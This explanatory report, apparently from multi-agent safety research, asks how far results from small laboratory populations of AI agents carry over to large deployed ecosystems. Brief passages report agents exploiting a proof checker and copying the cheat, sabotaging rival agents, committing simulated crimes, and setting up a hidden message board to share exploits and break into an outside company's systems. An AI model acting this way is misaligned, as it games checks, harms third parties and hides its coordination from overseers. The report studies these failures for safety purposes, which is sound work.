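# Scale, Heterogeneity and Time-Horizon Gaps Between Simulated and Deployed AI Agent Ecosystems

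## Laboratory populations and deployed populations of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions over many steps with little human direction. Most agents now run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an account of agents researching optimisation theory and physical science, defines agents as language models "connected to tools and run in a loop". The model receives a text description of its situation and picks a tool, such as a web browser or a code editor. The tool returns its result as text, and the loop repeats until the task ends.

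Agents also interact with one another, for example when they negotiate a price or one edits a file that another has just edited. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of these interactions into three types: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, that depends on their competing. All three can occur without a defective agent. Two assistants can each serve their owners faithfully and still come into conflict because the owners want different things. Testing agents one at a time will not reveal such failures, so researchers observe them interacting in groups.

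A laboratory population is a set of agents that researchers run together in an environment they control. A deployed ecosystem consists of agents that many parties have put to real use and that interact through shared markets, platforms or infrastructure. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A laboratory population usually has a single principal, the research team, even when the team gives its agents conflicting instructions, whereas a deployed ecosystem has many principals, most of them strangers to each other.

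A typical laboratory population holds a few dozen copies of one model and runs for hours or days. Deployed agents come from many developers, interact with people and stay in service for months, and their numbers may reach the millions. If failures that arise among millions of varied agents over months can also appear among dozens of copies of one model within hours, small experiments can warn of serious accidents. Otherwise, an experiment that finds no failures may do harm by reassuring people about a system that nobody has tested.

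### How large and how long

This line of experiments began with Smallville, a simulated town that Stanford researchers built in 2023 with 25 characters, each driven by a language model. A year later, the company Altera ran Project Sid, which put from ten to more than 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft. To get longer runs, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (*Emergence World*, 2026) built a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, and gave the agents persistent memories and a voting system. They ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four towns were homogeneous, with all ten agents running on the same model, and the fifth mixed the four models.

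Two company laboratories have run groups of agents on work tasks rather than simulations of town life. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, according to the technology site tbreak's report on their September 2026 paper. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents searching for security flaws in open-source software, groups of 10 to 80 agents writing a computer game for 12 hours, and three agents with incompatible instructions sharing one machine for four hours.

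Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026. Its design follows Reddit, where users post, comment and vote in communities devoted to particular topics, but its users are supposed to be agents. A person sets up an agent and writes its instructions, and the agent then reads, posts and replies with little supervision. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected the site's record up to 6 October 2026, about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments.

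| Population | Agents | Duration | Models | People and outside contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | 25 | 1–7 simulated days | One model | Closed sandbox |
| Project Sid | 10 to over 1,000 | 4 hours | One vendor | Minecraft sandbox |
| Emergence World | 10 in each of five worlds | 15 days | One model in four worlds, four models in the fifth | No human residents; live news, weather and internet |
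| Google DeepMind research swarm | 100 | 27 minutes for a cheat to sweep the open problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Researchers set the task; no human tip-offs about the cheating |
| Anthropic swarms | 3 to 80 | 4 to 12 hours for the timed runs | One Claude model per swarm | Researchers wrote the prompts |
| Moltbook | About 185,000 active, over 1.5 million registered | Eight months to October 2026 | Any agent on the OpenClaw software, with its owner's instructions | About 17,000 human owners |

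No laboratory population in the table comes near Moltbook in both size and duration. Moltbook had about 18,000 times as many active agents as one of the Emergence World towns, and its record covers about 17 times as many days. This is partly because every step an agent takes is a paid call to a model, so researchers who want more agents tend to settle for shorter runs. Cost also affects which models they study. Even with ten agents to a town, Akkil and colleagues chose the cheaper models in each vendor's range to keep a two-week run affordable, and they warn that the flagship models might behave differently.

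The Moltbook row also needs care, because the platform reported more than 1.5 million registered agents but only 184,909 of them, about 12%, posted or commented during the eight months. The security firm Wiz, whose investigation De Marzo and colleagues cite, traced the registered accounts to roughly 17,000 people, an average of 88 accounts each. Wiz also found that the site could not check whether an account was autonomous and did nothing to stop scripts from registering accounts in bulk. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then dropped quickly, eventually by more than a factor of ten.

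Moltbook has at least four populations, depending on whether one counts registrations, agents that ever did anything, agents active this week, or people. Any figure for the number of agents in real use, including the large round numbers in circulation, also depends on what is counted. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) forecasts that millions of agents from different organisations will "soon" interact online, so its figure is not a count of agents already in use.

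Moltbook is also an imperfect example of a deployed ecosystem. Its agents mostly talk, whereas an agent that buys, sells or maintains software can do damage with a single action. All of its agents run on the same OpenClaw framework, and 88 accounts under one owner are likely to vary less than 88 with separate owners. Moltbook is still valuable because nobody designed it as an experiment and its record is long.

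### Three claims a small experiment may support

External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. It must be judged separately for each claim drawn from an experiment, because the same run can be good evidence for one claim about deployed agents and nearly worthless for another. Three claims are especially easy to confuse: that a failure can happen (the possibility claim), how often it happens (the frequency claim), and that it does not happen (the absence claim).

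A little arithmetic separates them. Let c stand for a set of circumstances: how many agents there are, which models they run on, what their principals want, how long they have been running. Let p(c) be the chance that an interaction in those circumstances ends in the failure. Let w(c) be the share of all deployed interactions that take place in them. The rate of failure in the field is then

rate = Σ w(c) × p(c),

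where the sum runs over every set of circumstances that occurs. A laboratory experiment estimates p(c) for the few circumstances that researchers have built. It cannot supply w(c), which has to come from watching deployed agents.

The possibility claim needs only one term of that sum to be above zero, so a single run can be enough. In Google DeepMind's research swarm, for example, one agent found a hole in the program that checked the proofs, and others copied the trick. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* rightly describes the paper as a case study rather than a benchmark, which is sufficient to support a possibility claim.

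w(c) must also be above zero, because a failure that appears only in a contrived set-up has little practical importance if no deployed agent will ever meet that set-up. In one Anthropic experiment, three agents received orders to translate the same program into three different programming languages and began sabotaging each other. Anthropic designed the scenario after seeing related behaviour in real deployment, which is a good reason to think the result is relevant to deployed agents. Few other laboratory results have similar support.

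Repeating a simulation helps support the frequency claim but isn't enough to establish it. Anthropic ran its translation conflict 120 times for each model, which gives reasonable estimates of p(c) for episodes that ended in a truce and those that ended by force. But calculating a rate for deployed agents also requires knowing how often two real principals give incompatible orders to agents that both hold administrator rights over the same computer, and the runs don't measure that. Most long simulations don't even provide a good estimate of p(c), because each run is so expensive. Akkil and colleagues ran each of their towns several times and found the broad outcome consistent, but they report figures from one representative run per town and decline to make statistical claims about the models.

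The absence claim is the hardest to carry over from the laboratory to deployment, because the sum is zero only if p(c) is zero in every set of circumstances that occurs, including those that a laboratory can't reproduce. Deployment differs from the laboratory in many ways at once (more agents, unfamiliar models, human customers, months of accumulated memory), and any one of these differences could make p(c) greater than zero. A possibility claim is less vulnerable to them, since it tends to hold in deployment unless one of the differences acts as a safeguard.

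In Emergence World, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no theft, violence or arson in the town where all ten agents ran on that model, but the two Claude agents in the town with a mix of models committed three offences in 8,168 actions. Three offences are too few to prove that living alongside other models changed the Claude agents' behaviour, but they do show that zero offences is not a fixed property of the model.

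A test that finds no failure still has some value as evidence. It is stronger evidence when researchers have tried hard to provoke the failure, and stronger still when they understand the mechanism well enough to say what it requires. If a failure requires two agents and a shared file, and fifty attempts to produce it under those conditions have been unsuccessful, a larger population is less concerning. But researchers seldom know the mechanism of a collective failure before they have seen one.

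Developers' system cards, which describe how a new model performed on capability and safety tests, contain few tests of groups of agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson found one recurring test, a simulated vending-machine business in which agents compete, and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. When a system card lists no collective failures, it is therefore usually because the developer did not test for them.

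### The case for experimenting now, and the doubt

One response to these difficulties is to run far more experiments, and to start before anyone knows how well the results transfer. The argument for this is that agents' effect on a society depends both on what they are like when they arrive and on what happens as they interact with each other and with everyone else. Safety research has concentrated on the agents themselves, but the interactions also need attention unless a single system quickly outgrows all the others or agents become clever enough to solve their own coordination problems.

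Game theory can prove that a given rule leads to a given outcome among idealised players, but it covers only what the theorist thought to include. A detailed simulation can produce a dynamic that nobody had modelled, which theorists can then analyse. Armies have used war games for this purpose for more than a century, and epidemiologists use simulated populations. Experiments with AI agents have the further advantage that a laboratory population can contain the same models that companies are about to deploy, whereas a war game uses officers to stand in for an enemy. At least the individual agents are therefore real. Researchers could then vary one detail at a time and test, for instance, whether a safer disposition still helps when only a minority of agents have it.

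Advocates of this programme concede that its weakest point is generalising from short, simple experiments to a long and complicated reality. They expect the signal to improve as experiments grow, and they expect experiments to grow faster than the society they imitate for the near future. The record so far offers limited support for this view. Moltbook reached 124,000 weekly active agents during its launch in early 2026, while the Emergence World study, published that May, had ten agents in each town.

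Trying to close the gap creates two other problems. Someone has to review what the agents did, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports a swarm whose output would take its human supervisors months to review in full. Giving agents internet access also makes an experiment more realistic, but its failures can then harm people outside it. Anderson describes a cybersecurity evaluation that treated OpenAI agents as separate test subjects. The agents formed a population by setting up a hidden message board, shared exploits through it and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

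Major research funders now share the doubt about present experiments. On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Google.org announced a funding call worth up to $10 million for research on large populations of interacting agents. The text of the call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, distinguishes these populations by their number of principals. Most groups of agents in use today are teams directed by one principal, while ecosystems in which many principals' agents share infrastructure are only now emerging. The funders hold that work on the safety of individual models will not be sufficient for these ecosystems. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, raised a related concern in Heaven's *Google DeepMind is worried about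 what happens when millions of agents start*, saying that agents that work without human oversight and take instructions from other agents create a new class of risk.

Google DeepMind says that new collective behaviour can appear suddenly when large groups of agents interact, and that the tools to predict, measure or monitor such changes are lacking. If that is right, tests on a few dozen agents under one principal are weak grounds for claiming that a behaviour is absent. The research funding on offer is modest for a gap of this size. Grants run for one or two years and are worth up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on the tier, so the whole fund would pay for ten projects at the top rate. Applications closed on 8 August, and decisions are due in the autumn.

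The call lists realistic testbeds, including virtual marketplaces and simulated ecosystems, among its four priorities, and nobody on the sceptical side proposes to stop experimenting. The two sides disagree about how far to rely on today's small experiments while better ones are being built. Settling that will take evidence. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues asked for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments, and such a study needs the same failure measured in both places. There has been little time to collect these paired measurements for agents built on language models, but much more for older, simpler programs such as online sellers' pricing algorithms and the bots that edit Wikipedia.

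## How the number of agents changes what a population does

A thousand agents can behave differently from twenty even when they all run on the same model and do the same task. Statistical physicists use the term finite-size effect for behaviour that changes or disappears as the number of units in a system grows.

### Why chance decides small groups

Suppose that N agents independently choose between options A and B, each choosing A with probability 0.51. The expected share choosing A is 51% for any N, but in a single trial the share typically differs from this by about 0.5/√N. That is 10 percentage points for 24 agents, 1.6 points for 1,000 and 0.05 points for a million. Chance variation would therefore hide the one-point preference for A in a single trial with 24 agents, but not in one with a million.

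Agents that influence one another magnify the effect, because the lean then acts again and again. A biased random walk is the simplest model of this. Let a counter record how many of the N agents currently use A, and start it midway, at N/2. At each step the counter rises by one with probability p or falls by one with probability q = 1 − p. The process ends when the counter reaches N, so that everyone uses A, or 0, so that everyone uses B. Mathematicians call these end points absorbing states, because a walk that reaches one never leaves it. If p is greater than one half, A is the favoured option, and the chance that the population nevertheless ends at B is

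1 / (1 + (p/q)^(N/2)).

The formula follows from comparing each path with its mirror image. Reversing every step of a path from the midpoint to B gives a path from the midpoint to A. The path to B has N/2 more downward steps than upward ones, and the reverse is true of its mirror image, so the mirror image is (p/q)^(N/2) times as likely. Since this ratio is the same for every such pair of paths, the odds of A against B are (p/q)^(N/2) to 1.

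The table below gives results for three group sizes with p = 0.51. The middle column is the chance that B wins a single majority vote, with ties broken by a coin toss.

| Agents | B wins a single vote | Random walk ends at B |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 46% | 38% |
| 100 | 42% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 2 in a billion |

Even 1,000 agents pick the disfavoured option about a quarter of the time if they vote only once. The walk picks it far less often because with 1,000 agents it takes about 25,000 steps to finish, and the small lean adds up over those steps. A laboratory that ran the 24-agent walk 50 times would see B win about 19 times, which is too close to an even split to establish a lean.

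### The naming game, from two agents to a million

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in agents built on language models. They used the naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise. A program repeatedly draws two agents at random, and each picks one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt lists its last five encounters and doesn't mention a wider population. Points depend only on matching within a pair, yet repeated pairings nearly always lead the whole population to the same word.

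The study covered eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as her and his, and four models: Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. All populations were homogeneous. Flint and colleagues compared individual bias, how often an agent with an empty memory picks each word, with collective bias, how often a whole population settles on it.

With 24 agents, a population's preference often differed from that of its individual agents. When choosing between "American" and "Mexican", GPT-4o and Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" from the start, and interaction amplified the lean. They began neutral between "White" and "African", but interaction induced a bias towards "African". Between "straight" and "gay", individual agents leaned towards "straight", yet populations tended to settle on "gay". The direction also depended on the model. Given "her" and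 "his", Phi-4 and QwQ-32B populations converged on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his", although single agents on all four models started out nearly alike.

In the simplest mathematical version of the naming game, each agent has a fixed bias, and the population can only amplify it. Populations of language-model agents can do more because each agent's bias changes with the contents of its memory. The individual bias describes an agent only before its first encounter. After that, the outcome depends on how the model responds to mixed records, and that response may favor the opposite choice.

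For every model and word pair, one word, which Flint and colleagues call the strong word, won more often as the population grew. In GPT-4o populations choosing between White and African, the strong word won 59.9% of the time with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and practically always with 1,000. Above a critical population size, every run that reached agreement ended on the strong word. That size ranged from two agents (Llama on short and tall) to about 10,000 (QwQ-32B on Black and White), so a group large enough to test one model on one question may be far too small for another model or question.

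Population size could change the direction of the bias as well as its strength. Llama populations reversed from "straight" to "gay" only when they had at least six agents, so extrapolating from a test with four agents would have predicted the wrong word for larger populations. A likely reason is that the first few encounters can decide the outcome in a very small group, when agents have few or no memories and follow their initial bias. Larger groups take longer to agree, which gives the agents' responses to mixed records time to outweigh that bias.

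The critical size is a practical boundary that depends on the number of runs, because the random walk's chance of ending at B never reaches zero. With p = 0.51, the expected number of B endings drops below one at about 345 agents for 1,000 runs and at about 575 agents for 100,000 runs. The random-walk formula also doesn't predict the results of a large naming game from those of a small one. A walk tuned to match GPT-4o's 72.0% at ten agents would give the weak word a chance of about 1 in 13,000 at 100 agents, but the simulated chance was about 1 in 50.

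### How the large runs worked

Flint and colleagues used surrogate policies for the largest populations because live models would have been too slow and expensive. These populations reached a million agents, according to Quadir's announcement for City St George's, University of London. An agent that remembers up to five encounters, in each of which both agents choose one of two words, can be in only 1,365 memory states. For each state, the researchers gave the model the matching prompt and stored the probability it assigned to each word in a table. In the simulation, the program looks up an agent's memory state in the table and draws a word at random with the stored probabilities, without calling the model.

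In the 2025 preprint, Flint and colleagues checked a smaller table for Phi-4 against 1,000 live answers for each memory state. Four of the 64 states differed at the 5% significance level, where chance alone would produce about three. They also ran live populations for three combinations of model and word pair. The collective biases matched closely, though each comparison used only 20 or 50 live runs.

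These are good checks, but they can't detect very small errors in the table, and a larger population magnifies those errors just as it magnifies small leans. In a random walk with 1,000 agents, moving p from 0.501 to 0.499 cuts A's chance of winning from 88% to 12%. The surrogate results are therefore least reliable where the two words are most evenly matched, which is also where the critical size is likely to be largest. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) scores accuracy about single agents and accuracy about the population separately, because a change to a surrogate can improve one and worsen the other.

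For the limit of very large populations, Flint and colleagues turned to mean-field theory, which describes the average behaviour of a population so large that random fluctuations cancel. Let x_k be the share of agents in memory state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

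The term −x_k represents agents that leave state k as their memories update, and the double sum represents agents that enter it through every possible encounter. The equation contains no randomness, so a given starting point always leads to the same end. It usually has two resting points, one with every memory full of the strong word and one with every memory full of the weak word. For some combinations, only the strong resting point is stable. For others, both are stable, and a population that starts with empty memories settles on the strong word because that starting point is among those that lead to it.

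That last condition matters because deployed agents do not all start on the same day with empty memories. In the preprint's stability table, both resting points are stable for all eleven word pairs on GPT-4o and Phi-4, so a large population that began in agreement on the weak word could stay there for a long time. Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more" are a different exception because neither resting point is stable, and large populations keep using both words, while smaller ones agree on one.

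The experiment is deliberately simple. Any agent can meet any other, and the researchers chose words on which models tend to be biased. Flint and colleagues distinguish this bias, a mismatch between agents and their own group, from a departure from human values. When agents also gave short justifications for their choices, induced bias still appeared and still grew with population size, but whether reversal occurs in that version remains open. The study is strong evidence that group size can change both the strength and direction of a collective outcome, but it does not estimate how often that happens among agents doing useful work. Andrea Baronchelli, its senior author, concludes that testers should try a range of group sizes.

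### Failures that disappear in larger groups

A large population can also be safer than the small one tested in the laboratory. The weak word won about 40% of the time with three GPT-4o agents and almost never with 1,000. If the weak word had been the harmful outcome, the small experiment would have overstated the risk. Similarly, a few runs with small QwQ-32B populations never settled on either "husband" or "wife", while large populations reliably did.

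Adding agents makes a group's pooled judgement more accurate, provided the agents' errors are independent. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, simulated simple rule-following agents that pooled their judgements. Accuracy rose with the number of agents when each judged alone. When agents judged in turn and earlier answers influenced later ones, the group had the equivalent of only about four independent opinions, however large it grew.

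Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose a formula for this. A team of N agents is worth

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

independent ones, where c and β depend on the set-up. If β is at least 1, the effective size keeps growing in proportion to N. If β is 0, it can never exceed 1/c. With c = 0.1, for example, 100 agents are worth about nine independent ones and a million are worth ten. A failure that came from chance should therefore fade as the population grows, and one that the agents share should not. Running the same experiment at several sizes is a fairly cheap way to tell which kind it is.

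### The largest group that can still agree

In the naming game, larger populations usually become more certain to settle on a particular word. Other experiments have found that agreement itself breaks down as groups grow. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent a list of every other agent's current opinion and asked it to choose between two meaningless options. The chance that an agent chose the first option was close to

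P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the share of agents supporting that option minus the share supporting the other. Here β stands for the majority force, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at a very high β even a slim majority wins the agent over every time.

For most models, β fell as the list grew longer. Full agreement requires β to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size, N, so larger groups need a higher β. The critical group size, above which β is too low for full agreement, is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. Beyond the critical size, the time needed to agree grows exponentially with N, so in practice the group never agrees. When De Marzo and colleagues started with 150 Llama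 agents and split them by opinion each time a group failed to agree, the groups shrank until they were small enough to reach agreement.

Newer models change the result. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement with six models and found no decline in β, and so no critical size, for Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. GPT-4o's critical size also disappeared when the prompt included a tally of the opinions. Itkin concludes that the limit comes from the difficulty of reading a long list. That seems nearly right, except that GPT-4o's performance did not decline with the length of the list when Itkin asked only which opinion was more common. The model can apparently identify the majority opinion in a long list, but does so less reliably when asked which opinion to support.

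The two studies also use different standards of agreement. Itkin requires only a lasting majority, for which β must exceed 1. DeepSeek's β stays near 1.9, so it has no size limit by this standard, and about 97% of a large DeepSeek population would hold the majority opinion. De Marzo and colleagues require unanimity, which the same population would fail to reach beyond about 45 agents. Unanimity matters for decisions that need everyone's consent, but a lasting majority is enough for a shared naming convention, which can survive a few dissenters.

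*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) also required unanimity. Agents had 50 rounds to agree on one of their starting numbers and had no stake in which one they chose. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Most failures were timeouts. Some decline is inevitable because a single stray agent prevents agreement, and a larger group has more agents that might stray. But if agents strayed independently of one another, groups of 16 would have succeeded in only about 5% of runs, far below the observed rate.

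The study covered only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and wording mattered at least as much as size. Removing a warning about possible saboteurs raised the 14B model's success rate from 59.1% to 75.4%. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that conventional algorithms can guarantee agreement in a fully connected group if fewer than a third of the participants misbehave. The task is therefore solvable at any of these sizes, and the failures come from relying on conversation between agents to reach a decision.

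### Messages that fade and infections that last

Some safeguards work only in small groups. Wu and Xiao studied gossip in a donation game, where agents decide whether to give to a partner. Victims of selfish partners warn other agents. In a version with fixed rules, each victim warned four agents. As the population grew from 10 to 1,000, the share of decisions in which an agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%, and gossip came to have almost no effect on behaviour. The population size at which gossip failed was proportional to the number of agents each message reached times how long they remembered it.

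Wu and Xiao found a similar collapse with language-model agents. Gossip triggered ten sanctions in a group of eight, but in a group of 64 it reached none of 945 decisions. This happened because the warnings no longer reached the agents that needed them, not because the agents had become more forgiving. A laboratory that tested only the group of eight would find a safeguard that disappears in deployment. In the fixed-rule version, a public record of bad behaviour solved the problem because its coverage did not shrink as the population grew.

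Other processes die out in small populations but persist in large ones, and measles is the classic case. It spreads quickly and leaves survivors immune for life, so each epidemic runs out of people to infect. In a small town, the last few cases may by chance infect nobody, and measles disappears until a visitor brings it back. In a large city, enough cases remain to keep the disease going until more susceptible children are born.

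Epidemiologists call this threshold the critical community size. Conlan and Grenfell (2007), in *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles*, give a range of 250,000 to 500,000 people for urban communities. Bharti, Xia and colleagues (2008), in *Measles on the Edge*, put it at about 300,000 for England and Wales before vaccination, where epidemics spread outwards in waves from cities above the threshold.

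This threshold differs from the condition for starting an outbreak, which is that each case infects more than one other person on average. Measles can easily meet that condition in a village, where it will spread fast and then die out. The critical community size also varies with conditions. In Conlan and Grenfell's simulations, it rose when the annual birth rate went from 20 to 30 per thousand people, then fell sharply at 40. *Modelling transmission of Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus in camel populations* gives a range of 10,000 to 70,000 camels, depending on how easily the virus spreads, how seasonal births are and how the herds mix.

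A harmful trick that agents copy from one another could behave like measles if each agent eventually dropped it and learned to refuse it. Among fifty agents with no outside contact, as in an isolated village, the trick would then flare up and vanish. The researchers might conclude that such episodes end by themselves, when in a large population with a steady supply of new agents they would not. This is only an analogy, and the measles figures can't be used to estimate the threshold for agents, but it is a reason to be careful with laboratory failures that seem to resolve on their own.

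### Congestion

Adding agents also increases competition for anything they share. Among N agents there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs that could interfere with each other, so an eightfold increase from 10 agents to 80 multiplies the number of pairs by about 70.

Anthropic set swarms of agents to building a computer game in a shared code repository. The agents submitted their changes as pull requests, which are sets of edits that take effect only when someone merges them into the main version. As the swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of pull requests that ended up in the game fell, steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, the swarms running on those two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Edits often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

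Newer models did much better with the same number of agents. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, largely because each agent kept to its own files, which works only when the work can be divided cleanly. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a good deal of work on shared files. Anthropic also tried assigning roles to the agents and making one of them chief executive, but neither made much difference. The merge rate measures how smoothly the work flowed rather than its quality, since all the games were bad.

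In another Anthropic experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) cites a related real-world case in which programs gathering training data for language models sent so much traffic to small code-hosting sites that some went down.

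Some failures depend on the demand on a resource relative to its capacity. An experiment with a few dozen agents and a server with ample capacity may never produce such a failure, but researchers can often provoke it by giving the same population a smaller server.

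## Identical agents and mixed populations

Copies of one model overloaded Anthropic's job queue by all sending constant automated requests, a tactic that helps an agent only while its rivals don't use it. A larger server would have relieved the queue, but so would agents that behaved less alike. Anthropic connects the flood of requests to a wider tendency, in which agents that share a model and a situation often act alike even when they could do almost anything.

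In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents in a writers' workshop, free to choose any subject, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission" in several runs. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

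In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models the same open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, and measured how often two subjects gave the same answer. When matching was rewarded, copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. Copies still agreed 27% of the time when differing was rewarded, while people agreed only 3.5% of the time. The models' written reasoning often included the right strategy of picking something obscure, but two copies can easily pick the same obscure thing. Pairs of different models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) also reports that copies are good at matching, and that copies of several open-weight models (those anyone can download) fall below the game-theoretic benchmark when they have to differ.

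### What another copy adds

Suppose that N agents each make a choice that can be written as a number, such as a bid, or 1 for option A and 0 for option B. Each choice has variance σ², and every pair of choices has correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

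The term (1 − ρ)/N shrinks as agents are added, but ρ stays. The average of n independent choices would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of independent agents,

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

which is Bertalanič and Fortuna's formula with β = 0 and c = ρ, so its ceiling is 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, 30 agents count as about 4.4 independent ones and a million count as only 5. Going from 30 agents to a million reduces the typical swing of the average by about 6%.

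It may seem odd that copies are correlated at all when they can't see each other. Given identical prompts, each copy makes its own random draw from the same probabilities, like separate tosses of one loaded coin. The correlation appears when the situation changes, because the coin's bias then changes for every copy at once. If p is the chance of choosing A in a given situation and p̄ is its average over all situations, then

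ρ = Var(p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

A model that chooses A half the time in every situation has ρ = 0. One that always chooses A in half of the situations and never in the rest has ρ = 1, even though it also chooses A half the time overall. Adding copies of a model averages out the randomness in individual choices but does not change the model's probability of choosing A in a given situation. A million copies therefore measure that probability very precisely but provide no information about other models or situations.

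This partly helps small laboratories, since 30 copies show swings of nearly the same size as a million copies would. But a laboratory will overstate the swings if the deployed population is more varied than its own. If the correlation were 0.05 in the field and 0.2 in the laboratory, 30 laboratory copies would show swings more than twice as large as those in the field.

### Four kinds of variety

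Agents can differ in the models they run on, their instructions and memories, the principals they serve, or their capability. Agents in a deployed ecosystem differ in all four ways at once. Most laboratories vary only the instructions, which takes almost no effort.

Even a trivial difference in instructions can matter. In the last round of an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each submitted one job to either server A, which could handle six jobs, or server B, which could handle two. The group could therefore complete at most eight jobs. If every agent independently chooses A with the same probability, the best possible average is 7.4 jobs, at a probability of about 74%. But after the agents had seen evidence that A was working again after a failure, four of the five models tested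 sent nearly every job to A and completed only about six.

The researchers then added a number to each prompt without saying what it was for. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number, groups running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average. When each agent saw a different number, the groups completed 7.25. Both conditions used the same prompts, distributed differently among the groups, and the overall share of agents choosing A hardly changed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also improved, from 5.50 to 7.25. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A whatever the number, so different inputs help only if the model's choice depends on them.

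Many simulations give copies of one model different personas and treat the result as a varied population. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, tested how much personas contribute to that variation. They simulated a social network of 20 to 40 agents, took the personas from Moltbook accounts, and rotated five small open-weight models among them. In networks with two models, an agent's model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post and its persona explained 8.6%. With four models, the model explained 31.7% and the persona 5.6%.

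Part of that rise may be due to which models were included. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted unusually many comments and Mistral's Magistral-Small unusually few. Every four-model network contained both, but most two-model networks did not. Even so, an experiment that varies only the personas omits a source of difference at least as large as the personas themselves.

Agents that run on different models often differ in capability, even when the models come from one vendor. Anthropic had agents choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. Testing only the strongest model therefore leaves out the agents that are easiest to deceive.

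### How alike different vendors' models are

Mixing models adds little variety if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors overlapped more among the more accurate models, even those from different vendors.

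More recent work often expresses the overlap as an effective number. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave models tasks that included judging whether one statement follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares errors in forecasting. The table applies the formula for N_eff to all three papers.

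| Source | Models | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine, from seven vendors | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

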